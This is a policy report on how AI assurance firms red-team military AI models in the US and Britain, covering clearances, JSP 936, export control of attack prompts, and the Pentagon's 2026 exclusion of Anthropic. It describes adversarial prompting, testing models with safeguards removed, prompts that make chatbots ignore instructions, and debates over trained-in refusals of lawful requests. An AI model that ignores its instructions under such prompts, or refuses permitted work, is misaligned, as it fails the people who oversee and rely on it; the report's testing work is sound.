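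By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Experts from other agencies could take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST doesn't say how many of the evaluations, if any, used classified networks or data. The centre has recently published mostly assessments of Chinese models and guidance on testing methods, although Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports in June that officials had told the centre to stop publishing findings on frontier models.

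The National Security Agency's (NSA) role is more clearly classified. The June executive order requires a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer such models for up to 30 days of government access before giving them to other trusted partners. Developers will receive the government's assessments only "as appropriate". One critic quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) said a company can decline to hand over its model but can't see or contest the benchmark.

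Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that customers won't know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass, so they will learn little from this process either. Publishing the tests could help attackers, but a pass mark that nobody outside government knows is a poor basis for comparing models. The Army would need its own tests anyway, because a model with modest hacking skills can still leak war plans.

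The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as one run by MITRE, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict them from working for the developers they would assess. The extra review would add time and cost, and the government would still make the final decision. The proposal would send the most sensitive testing to established non-profits, so a startup that wanted part of that work would probably have to supply them with tools.

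## How Britain and other allies vet AI assurance firms

Armed forces in several countries are under pressure to buy AI faster. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm research institute, found that they are trying different ways to establish that the AI is lawful, safe and reliable. British officials ask an assurance firm much the same questions as American officials do, but they need to clear the company itself less often.

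Suppose the example firm were based in London, with one British co-founder, one foreign co-founder who owns 30% of the shares, and the same 12% European investor. Its engineers could test a Secret model at a British Army site without the firm holding a facility clearance. But the firm would have a smaller home market and would find it much harder to sell to the Pentagon.

### What JSP 936 requires

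Britain's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The current version, 1.1, dates from November 2024. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years but does not appear to have published a new version as of early December 2026.

JSP 936 binds the ministry's own staff, so its requirements reach a supplier through the contract. It covers AI that supports planning, targeting or personnel work, and leaves out search engines and low-risk uses of office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. Several requirements would affect the example firm directly:

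| What the project must do | What this means for the firm |
|---|---|
| Test the AI across its intended conditions, at their limits and beyond them | Hostile prompts can supply part of the required evidence |
| Keep training, test and verification data separate | The firm must keep its final set of prompts away from the developer |
| Test old and new behaviour after an update | A new model version means more paid testing |
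| Analyse differences between the test system and the real one | The firm has to record which databases and permissions its test copy lacked |
| Document the origin of all training and test data | The firm may be unable to do this for an AI judge built by someone else |
| Give a model at least the same classification as the data used to develop it | A judge tuned on Secret transcripts can't go back to the firm's office |

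Ministry teams must also require suppliers to show that they are competent to do the work. A supplier that uses third-party software must argue convincingly that this doesn't undermine confidence in the result. Any document that AI helped to produce must include a statement saying so, and a red-teaming report scored by an AI judge would therefore need one.

Few developers of commercial models could document all their training data. The ministry admits that JSP 936 in many ways describes an ideal, and lets teams that fall short assess the risk and plan how to comply. If the weaknesses in the evidence create too much risk, the team must not adopt the AI, so the decision depends heavily on the official responsible for the risk.

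The ministry rates AI risk on five levels but has not yet published the minimum assurance needed at each one. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that it do so. JSP 936 does suggest one useful yardstick, the risk posed by the people or older system that the AI replaces. A project may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. If Army clerks wrongly release protected details in 1% of replies, 299 trials on realistic requests without a wrongful release would support the claim that the model does better, though they wouldn't show how it performs against an attacker.

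In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which helps the armed forces adopt AI, published more practical guidance in a handbook with templates for model cards (short records of a model's purpose, performance and limits) and system cards, which describe the larger system around the model. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that suppliers don't have to appoint their own version of the Ministry of Defence's Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee compliance in each part of defence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on these officers' work. The officers will still expect evidence about the whole system, so the example firm should deliver its results in the handbook's format.

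The Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, a policy paper updated on 30 January 2026, calls for testing throughout a system's life. The ministry expects that some software-based systems will need updates within minutes or hours, too quickly for a separate acceptance test of each update. In the paper, it promises innovation money and support for small testing firms but sets no pass marks for AI. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a 2026 analysis identified eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including managing evidence and how people work with AI.

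### Who does the testing in Britain

Advai is the clearest British counterpart to the example firm. It worked with the Royal Navy and a Home Office unit on what the ministry describes as its first independent side-by-side tests of AI models from several suppliers. It then helped build the AI Model Arena, a platform where suppliers test their models on defence tasks. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* says the platform measures performance, reliability, robustness and security. The centre announced the pilot in November 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* reports that it went live in March 2026.

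The Arena can assess up to 100 models at once. The top scorer among that many probably had some luck as well as skill, so its score will tend to fall in a second test. The ministry should therefore retest the finalists on new tasks before it buys anything. It already plans fuller testing before deployment, since the Arena is meant only to narrow the field.

Advai is also one of five companies named in a £17.5 million award for technical support to the Defence AI Centre, alongside Capgemini, Deloitte, Applied Data Science Partners and Rowden Technologies. Find a Tender, the government's contracts website, records 49 bids. The award also covers data and generative AI work, so only part of the £17.5 million is for assurance.

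QinetiQ, a much larger company, runs tests at 16 ministry sites under a long-term agreement. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) credit this arrangement with Europe's first successful demonstration of a piloted aircraft teamed with an autonomous one. A startup could not easily replace the ranges and aircraft needed for such tests, but it could test the software by attacking it.

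Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 people or groups from government and industry in 2025. Several called outside firms "critical" because defence lacks the staff to do all its own assurance. Yet buyers struggle to tell good firms from bad ones, and no certification scheme exists. Some officials also distrust products developed outside government control. Intelligence agencies tend to do the work themselves and use outside tools only for specialised tasks, so they would be harder to sell to than the Army.

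One interviewee wanted the government to set criteria and thresholds, outside firms to test against them, and the government to validate the results. CSIS proposes something similar, with a defence certificate on top of a civilian one and separate contracts for assurance. Separate contracts would suit the example firm because it could sell its tests without first joining the model developer's team.

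### Clearing the company and its people

Britain's Facility Security Clearance, formerly called List X, covers a particular site, so a supplier with several premises may need several clearances (*MOD Facility Security Clearance Policy and Guidance*, 2024). As in the United States, a supplier can't apply without a sponsor, which can be the Ministry of Defence, another government department, an already cleared company, NATO, or a foreign government or its contractor (Ministry of Defence, *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, updated 15 April 2026).

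The sponsor must have a contract at Secret or above that requires the company to do the work, or hold classified material, on its own premises. The example firm's engineers would work at an Army site, so the firm wouldn't meet this condition and wouldn't need the clearance. An American company needs a facility clearance even for that kind of work. If the London firm later wanted to write its full report in its own office, it would need a sponsor and a secure site.

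The British system also makes it easier to compete for a first contract. A company doesn't need List X status to bid, according to official guidance that Wired-Gov reprinted. Security Cleared Jobs' *What does Facility Security Clearance mean for contractors?* adds that there are exceptions, and that the clearance must be in place before the contract begins. But buyers may still prefer companies they already know. Karner and colleagues found that police organisations returned to the same few vetted firms because they couldn't describe sensitive needs to the whole market.

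For classified work, the ministry sends the company a security aspects letter, which serves a similar purpose to the American Form 254. The letter defines which parts of the contract are sensitive or secret, and the company must confirm that it will comply. The company should ask for the letter to cover successful prompts, transcripts and scores, as it should with an American classification guide.

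People go through one of several levels of vetting. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard is a pre-employment check of identity, work history and criminal record. A Counter Terrorist Check is for people who work near likely targets or with certain sensitive material. A Security Check allows regular access to Secret information, and Developed Vetting, which includes an interview, allows regular access to Top Secret. The example firm's engineers would need a Security Check.

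United Kingdom Security Vetting returns any clearance application that lacks a sponsor. The Army project could sponsor the engineers directly. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) also lets approved contractors sponsor their own staff if they manage the risks of employing vetted people. ADS (2025), a trade body for defence companies, may sponsor its members' staff case by case. The ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, screens research workers who don't already hold a suitable clearance.

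In January 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that the vetting service aimed to complete a Security Check in 25 days and Developed Vetting in 95, and was missing the second target. Waits may have changed a lot since then, so the firm should ask its sponsor for current figures before it promises a start date.

| Approval | Who sponsors or starts it | What officials check | Time | Foreign owners and nationals |
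|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK facility clearance | A contracting authority | Whether the company can protect Secret material at one site | The ministry's guidance gives no standard time | Officials consider ownership case by case |
| US facility clearance | A government body or cleared contractor | Ownership, key managers and security staff | 4 to 6 months, by DARPA's estimate | Formal FOCI review and remedies |
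| UK Security Check | A sponsor with a vetting account | Criminal, financial and security records | 25-day target in 2023 | Foreign nationals can qualify, usually after five years in Britain |
| US Secret clearance | The cleared employer | Background, finances and foreign contacts | About 3 months, by DARPA's estimate | Citizens only, with rare exceptions |
| UK Cyber Security Model | The project sets a level for the contract | Up to 144 security controls | Depends on the gaps to fix | No separate ownership test |
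| US CMMC Level 2 | The programme office sets the level | 110 requirements | Depends on the gaps to fix | No separate ownership test |

The nationality rule would make the biggest difference to the firm's research. Three of its six attack researchers are foreign nationals, and in Britain they could apply for a Security Check if they had lived there long enough. If they passed, the researcher who invented an attack might be able to watch it fail and improve it on the spot. The three still couldn't see material marked "UK EYES ONLY", which is normally for British nationals.

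Ownership would probably cause less trouble too. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, anyone buying into a firm in certain sensitive sectors, including AI and defence, must get government approval before their stake rises above 25%, whether they are British or foreign. The European investor's 12% stake is too small to trigger this rule, although ministers can examine a smaller stake that brings real influence. Transferring any of the co-founder's 30% after the firm began its AI work would warrant legal advice.

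### The Cyber Security Model

Britain's cyber rules for defence suppliers long predate the AI assurance business. Under the Cyber Security Model, the project team rates the cyber risk of each contract from level 0 to level 3. The supplier then completes a questionnaire about its controls. Defence Standard 05-138 sets out what each level requires. Its 2024 edition, Issue 4, lists 101 controls for level 1, 139 for level 2 and 144 for level 3. Level 0 requires little more than Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security certificate.

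A company that can't meet the required level may propose a plan to close the gaps, which the project can accept or refuse. This gives a startup more room to negotiate than CMMC, under which most gaps worth more than one point must be closed first. Two projects may therefore treat the same weakness differently.

The Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), an index updated on 2 December 2026, lists recent changes to the rules. A 2025 notice put version 4 of the model into effect, and notices in 2026 clarified its scope and covered the use of a new certificate, Defence Cyber Certification, as proof of compliance. Outside assessors check companies for this certificate, which lasts three years. Britain was therefore expanding the use of outside assessors at about the time the Pentagon suspended its audits.

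A firm with customers in both countries has to satisfy both lists of controls. Much of the work overlaps, because both lists cover access, logging and incident response, but a British certificate won't replace the American score. The firm should keep one record of evidence for both so it doesn't have to test the same control twice.

### What the small-firm programmes pay

UK Defence Innovation, a new unit with about £400 million a year, is meant to get new technology to the armed forces quickly. The Defence and Security Accelerator's *Delivering Future Advantage Through Testing and Evaluation* describes one of its competitions, which offered a total of £1 million for portable test equipment and new ways to help regulators. The competition closed on 20 January 2026. Five companies sharing the money equally would each have received £200,000, less than three weeks of the example firm's payroll.

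NATO's DIANA accelerator supports startups from across the alliance. In recent rounds it has paid companies €100,000 for a first phase of about six months, and up to €300,000 more if they reach a second. They also get training, access to test centres and introductions to several armed forces. For the example firm, those introductions would be worth more than the first payment.

Neither programme gives a company a clearance. A British facility clearance requires a Secret contract and work on the company's premises, and an unclassified grant meets neither condition. NATO can sponsor a British company only when a contract requires the company to hold NATO material at Confidential or above.

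Larger contracts may also come faster. Since April 2026 the ministry has put software and AI purchases through a three-month fast-track process. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years, according to CSIS. A Security Check could be completed within three months if the 25-day target held, but a new secure site might not be ready in that time. CSIS also reports that a March 2026 directive told departments to prioritise British suppliers of AI, which would help the firm in London and hurt it if it stayed in America.

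Civilian programmes could pay for some of the groundwork. The science department has planned an £11 million fund for AI assurance, and the National Physical Laboratory has a new £10.5 million centre for measuring AI. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* argues that owning computers and data gives Britain little control if it can't evaluate an AI system under real operating conditions. Some techUK members would sell those evaluations, so the argument serves their interests, but it is fair because a model on a British server can still fail in ways nobody in Britain has tested for.

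### Export control of tests and findings

An assurance firm can break export law without shipping anything, because an email or a conversation can count as an export. Two sets of American rules matter most. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover items on the US Munitions List, the technical data needed to design, operate or test them, and helping foreigners with such work. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most other commercial and dual-use technology.

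| Item | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| General red-teaming software also sold to banks | EAR, usually with no licence needed for Britain |
| Tools that create or deliver malicious code | EAR, possibly under the controls on intrusion software |
| Attack methods that the firm has lawfully published | Normally outside both |
| A list of prompts that break a US targeting system | Probably ITAR technical data |
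| Advice to a British unit on testing that system | Probably an ITAR defence service |

Whether export controls cover a prompt depends more on how the customer uses the model than on the prompt's wording. A sentence that makes a commercial chatbot ignore its instructions may be harmless to export, but the same sentence could be controlled once a report links it to a weakness in an American weapon. American controls also apply to the data abroad, so even if the London firm received that report lawfully, it would still need authority to pass it to a customer in a third country. JSP 936 tells projects to consider foreign controls on data as well as models, so that Britain can maintain and change the AI it buys.

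The AUKUS partners, Australia, Britain and the United States, have removed many export licence requirements between them. Since 1 September 2024, an exemption in ITAR section 126.7 has allowed licence-free transfers among approved companies and government bodies in the three countries. To use it, a London firm would have to become an authorised user and check that each item is not on the list of excluded technologies. The US Commerce Department had already relaxed most EAR licence requirements for Britain and Australia in April 2024.

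Britain also controls defence information leaving the country. A company generally needs clearance under the Form 680 process before it releases sensitive or classified British defence information to a foreign customer, and it may also need an export licence. If the example firm stayed in America and tested a British Army model, its engineers would have to get these permissions before sending results home.

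### Using a clearance in another country

Allies recognise one another's clearances through security agreements, but a foreign clearance doesn't guarantee access to information. The visitor's government confirms that the person or site is cleared, and the host then decides whether the visitor needs the information. Either country may also have restricted the information to its own citizens, using markings such as "NOFORN" in the United States, "UK EYES ONLY" in Britain and "AUSTEO" in Australia.

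Under these limits, a London engineer who helps to red-team an American model can't read the combined findings if an official marks them NOFORN, even if the engineer found one of the weaknesses. Before the test, the firm should ask for separate findings marked for release to Britain, because removing a restriction afterwards takes longer.

British staff must send a request for a classified visit to the United States to the Industry Security Assurance Centre's visits office at least 35 working days (seven weeks) ahead. A model updated monthly could change once or twice in that time. A recurring request allows unlimited visits for up to 12 months but covers only the sites and subject it names, so the firm should include retests in the original request.

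Britain's framework agreement with France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden simplifies some visits by letting cleared sites arrange them directly, up to Secret, for projects that the governments have agreed to share. Many allied countries also let sites arrange visits of up to 21 days themselves if the material is no more sensitive than OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, roughly the British equivalent of CUI.

To take on classified Pentagon work as a company, the London firm would need a cleared American subsidiary; a visit doesn't give it that right. The subsidiary would probably need a special security agreement because its owners would be British.

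### Australia and the European Union

Australia's Defence Industry Security Program assesses companies in four areas: governance, staff, premises, and information and cyber security. Membership runs from entry level to level 3. Levels 1, 2 and 3 correspond to the Australian classifications Protected, Secret and Top Secret. A company can hold different levels in different areas, so the example firm could seek Secret status for its staff without building a Secret office.

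Since a reform in April 2019, companies in Australia have been able to apply without first winning a defence contract. DARPA's BRIDGES pilot was meant to lower the same barrier in the United States. Australian officials also examine foreign ownership, control and influence, and clearances normally require Australian citizenship. Australia would therefore be easier than the United States for a company seeking its first contract, but no easier for the company's foreign researchers.

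Two EU rules could affect the London firm. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the firm also sold an AI judge to a bank, the exemption wouldn't cover that sale. A 2021 regulation generally limits European Defence Fund support to companies that are based in the EU or Norway and not controlled from elsewhere, so a London firm could not normally receive the fund's grants. Opening a Dutch office wouldn't change that unless the Dutch government provided approved security guarantees.

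The example firm should stay in America while the US Army is its main customer, since moving would turn the whole company into a foreign supplier. London would be the better base if the British Army wanted the product first, because half of the firm's attack researchers could then be eligible to work on the classified tests. A firm that wants both customers should set up a subsidiary in the second country only once a buyer there has agreed to pay for the work and sponsor the clearances.

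## What happens when a supplier limits how the military may use its AI

Before it signs a contract in either country, the example firm has to decide whether to limit how the customer may use its product. Software companies routinely set such limits in their licences. In 2026, however, the Pentagon excluded Claude's developer, Anthropic, from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether the exclusion was legal.

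### How the dispute developed

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial policy and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and strike a target on its own.

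The August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months.

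On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule, requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the department buys AI services. The clause leaves legal limits in place but removes any that the supplier adds, so the department's own lawyers and commanders decide which uses are acceptable. A model may still refuse a lawful request because of its training.

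Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that allows the government to exclude a supplier whose product endangers national security systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential.

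Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Under a memorandum of 5 March, officials had to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks within 180 days, by about 1 September, and write the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies.

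### The case for each side

Pentagon officials argue that an elected government decides what its armed forces may lawfully do, and answers to voters, Congress and the courts for the decision. A supplier that forbids a lawful use makes part of that decision without answering to any of them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses, commanders can't be certain what the AI will do for them.

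This uncertainty is worse when a limit is vague. Suppose an AI system ranks targets and recommends a strike, and an officer has ten seconds to approve it. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is autonomous warfare, and the disagreement might arise during a battle. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a comment to another software vendor. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. Still, a commander would not want an operation to depend on the outcome of such a conversation.

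Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. A supplier that knows how its product fails has good reason to restrict its use, much as a crane manufacturer sets a maximum load. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records about Americans but lack the staff to combine them into a profile of each person, which a model could do in days. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

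The company said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its two limits had been in force for two years, during which the government praised Claude and gave the company a Top Secret clearance.

Reliability is the stronger argument for a supplier to make, because testers can check it. The Pentagon could define the targeting task, set a maximum error rate and measure whether Claude stays within it. The California order says Anthropic based its view on training and testing but gives no error rates from either side, so the public record doesn't show how far Claude fell short. If a later version passed such a test, Anthropic would lose this reason for the limit.

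The argument about surveillance is an argument for stricter law. It may be right, but a contract is a weak way to limit surveillance, because the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a rival that accepts its terms. Congress could instead set one rule for every supplier.

### The two laws

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
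|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose acts create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
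| Main safeguards | Consultation inside the Pentagon and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to reply, which the agency may delay if the matter is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost 2–1 on 25 September |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

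### Why Anthropic won in California

Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial. She held that the 2011 law targets covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its position openly, and insisting on a contract term doesn't make a supplier a potential saboteur.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, although the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude. Regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. In his four-page memorandum, which was the government's whole rationale, he wrote that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded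 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process by giving it no chance to respond before the ban.

The government's technical argument had changed by then. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Once it was clear that it couldn't, government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many technology vendors could do the same, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The order also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. This is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

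The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin rejected only the claim that the president had exceeded his own powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the order. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. In the majority's view, the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

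The case then depended on the meaning of two verbs in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that these words imply bad intent because they are listed beside sabotage and malicious functions. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority rejected this argument. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, Anthropic's reasons for its actions don't matter.

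The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that the Pentagon had promptly notified the company and given it a fair chance to contest the decision, though only after excluding it.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the law's legislative history, and concluded that Congress was worried about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor is a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

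The different wording explains part of the conflict between the courts. An American company that resists the government openly is hard to describe as "an adversary", but it clearly falls under "any person". The courts also deferred to the government to different degrees. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war. Lin looked for evidence of a specific threat and found none.

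The majority's point about trained-in restrictions has more factual support than the Pentagon's original claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down, because models do refuse requests. But the best-documented refusals, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered in 2025 and Anthropic helped to fix, are much less alarming than the word "manipulate" suggests.

The Army could measure the risk that Claude will refuse lawful military requests. If Claude answered 2,995 realistic requests of this kind without refusing any, the Army could be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than one in a thousand. The test wouldn't rule out a hidden trigger, but it couldn't do so for any other supplier's models either.

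Under Henderson's reading of the law, suppliers can know in advance where the line is. Almost any software licence "denies" something in the majority's sense. For example, a company that sells 50 logins and refuses to provide a fifty-first has declined to allow a use. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary, but a startup can't plan around a customer's judgment of its own needs.

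On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are too few for a precise forecast, and an earlier prediction about this dispute was only partly right. On 2 March, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation "a show of force that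 will not stick". That was correct for the California case, but the exclusion under the 2018 law has been in force for nine months.

### What the two rulings leave in force

| Activity | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon uses Claude on its own systems | The exclusion stands under the 2018 law |
| A contractor uses Claude in its work for the Pentagon | The exclusion stands |
| The same contractor uses Claude for a bank | Allowed, because Hegseth's wider ban had no legal basis |
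| A civilian agency uses Claude | Allowed in most cases, because Lin found the government-wide ban unlawful, but the agency may choose another supplier |

A small company could lose its business before a court ruled. More than six months passed between the designation and the D.C. Circuit's decision, and the exclusion under the 2018 law applied throughout. In that time, the example firm would have spent about $2.8 million on payroll, plus legal fees. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 but could afford to fight in two courts at once. The example firm would probably have had to accept the Pentagon's terms or leave the defence market.

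### When the excluded model is inside an assurance product

If the example firm had used Claude as its AI judge, it would have to replace the judge even though the firm never asked the Army to accept any limits. MeriTalk reported in April that the designation blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Under the March memorandum, officials are to write the ban into those contracts.

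If the firm replaces the judge, the new one may be stricter or more lenient, so an apparent improvement in the Army's model could come entirely from the change. The firm would have to scan the replacement and compare its scores with human verdicts, as it would for any new version of the judge. For the comparison, it could use the 600 transcripts that an Army officer has already read, so it should ask the Army to keep them and their scores at the site after each test.

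The rules are less clear when a contractor's staff used the excluded model only to write code or draft a report. Trade associations told the California court that their members had "no clear guidance" on work that Anthropic's models had helped produce. The regulations under the 2011 law exempt equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract, but the surviving exclusion is based on the 2018 law, so the contractor should ask the contracting officer for a written answer rather than rely on that exemption.

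Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping would be simple for a radio manufacturer, but an assurance firm's commercial customers may want it to test Claude. The firm could instead ban Anthropic's models only from the small, separate network it uses for defence work.

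Under Hegseth's original announcement, a firm working for the Army would have had to choose between the Army and Anthropic if Anthropic had hired it to red-team Claude before a public release, even though the two jobs were unrelated. Many of the people best qualified to test military AI also test models for the companies that build them, so a ban like this could leave the Pentagon with fewer good testers.

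**Subcontractors.** The 2018 law lets an agency bar subcontracts that use an excluded supplier to do the agency's work. A prime contractor will therefore pass the ban on to its subcontractors, and may ask for more than the law requires, as some primes do with CMMC. It might want a promise that the firm uses no Anthropic product anywhere. The firm should offer a narrower promise that covers only work under that subcontract, and check that it is true before signing. A coding assistant or transcription service may run on Claude without its vendor saying so, so the firm needs a list of its tools and the models they use. A knowingly false statement could bring liability under the False Claims Act.

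**Dependence on one supplier.** The firm should keep a second judge, from a different developer, tested and ready. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but a prime contractor could demand a change much sooner. Running both judges on a sample of transcripts would also be useful when neither needs replacing, because a human reviewer could check the transcripts on which they disagree. An open-weight model is a sensible choice for the second judge because its developer can't withdraw copies the firm already has. The government could still exclude it, so an open-weight model from a Chinese company would be a poor choice for defence work.

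### Declining, restricting and disabling

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto" over military operations. The word covers several kinds of behaviour that give a supplier very different amounts of power:

| What the supplier does | Power over the customer's system | Risk of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the contract | None, because the customer never has the product | Low |
| Restricts use in the contract | The customer can break the promise, and the supplier can then complain or sue | Low on Lin's reading of the 2011 law, real on the majority's reading of the 2018 law |
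| Builds a limit into the product | The limit operates without any further action by the supplier | High on the majority's reading |
| Keeps a way to switch the product off | The supplier can act at any moment, including during an operation | Highest |

Anthropic restricted the Pentagon's use of Claude in its contract and trained limits into the model. It could not switch Claude off on Pentagon systems or enforce the two prohibitions technically, but in its early case the Pentagon treated the company as if it could do both.

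Declining also carries some risk, since Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel supply. He is much less likely to do this to a 25-person company with several competitors.

### A refusal to work on autonomous weapons

If some of the example firm's engineers did not want to work on autonomous weapons, the firm could offer only to test planning and logistics software. Lin's ruling and Thayer's statement are both consistent with this. The Army would know from the start what it was buying, and nothing in its systems would depend on the engineers' views.

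A licence that forbids the Army to use the firm's software on autonomous weapons is riskier. It puts the firm in Anthropic's position, because it restricts a lawful use of a product the Army already has. It also conflicts with the January rule if the contract counts as one for AI services, which is quite likely because the software contains an AI judge. If the software also checked what it was testing and refused to attack a weapon's control system, the firm would have built in the kind of limit that worried the majority.

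Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of weapons the company thought unreliable, but a red-teaming firm that refuses to test such a weapon doesn't keep it out of service and may leave the Army with a less capable tester. Engineers who fear unreliable weapons therefore have a good reason to test them, provided the Army takes the results seriously.

### A right to publish findings

A right to publish doesn't limit how the Army uses anything, so it shouldn't create a supply-chain risk under either law. Taking findings out of a military system without permission might create one, since the 2018 law covers people who "extract data". A contract can't give the firm a right to publish classified results, and the firm needs the government's approval before releasing controlled unclassified information (CUI).

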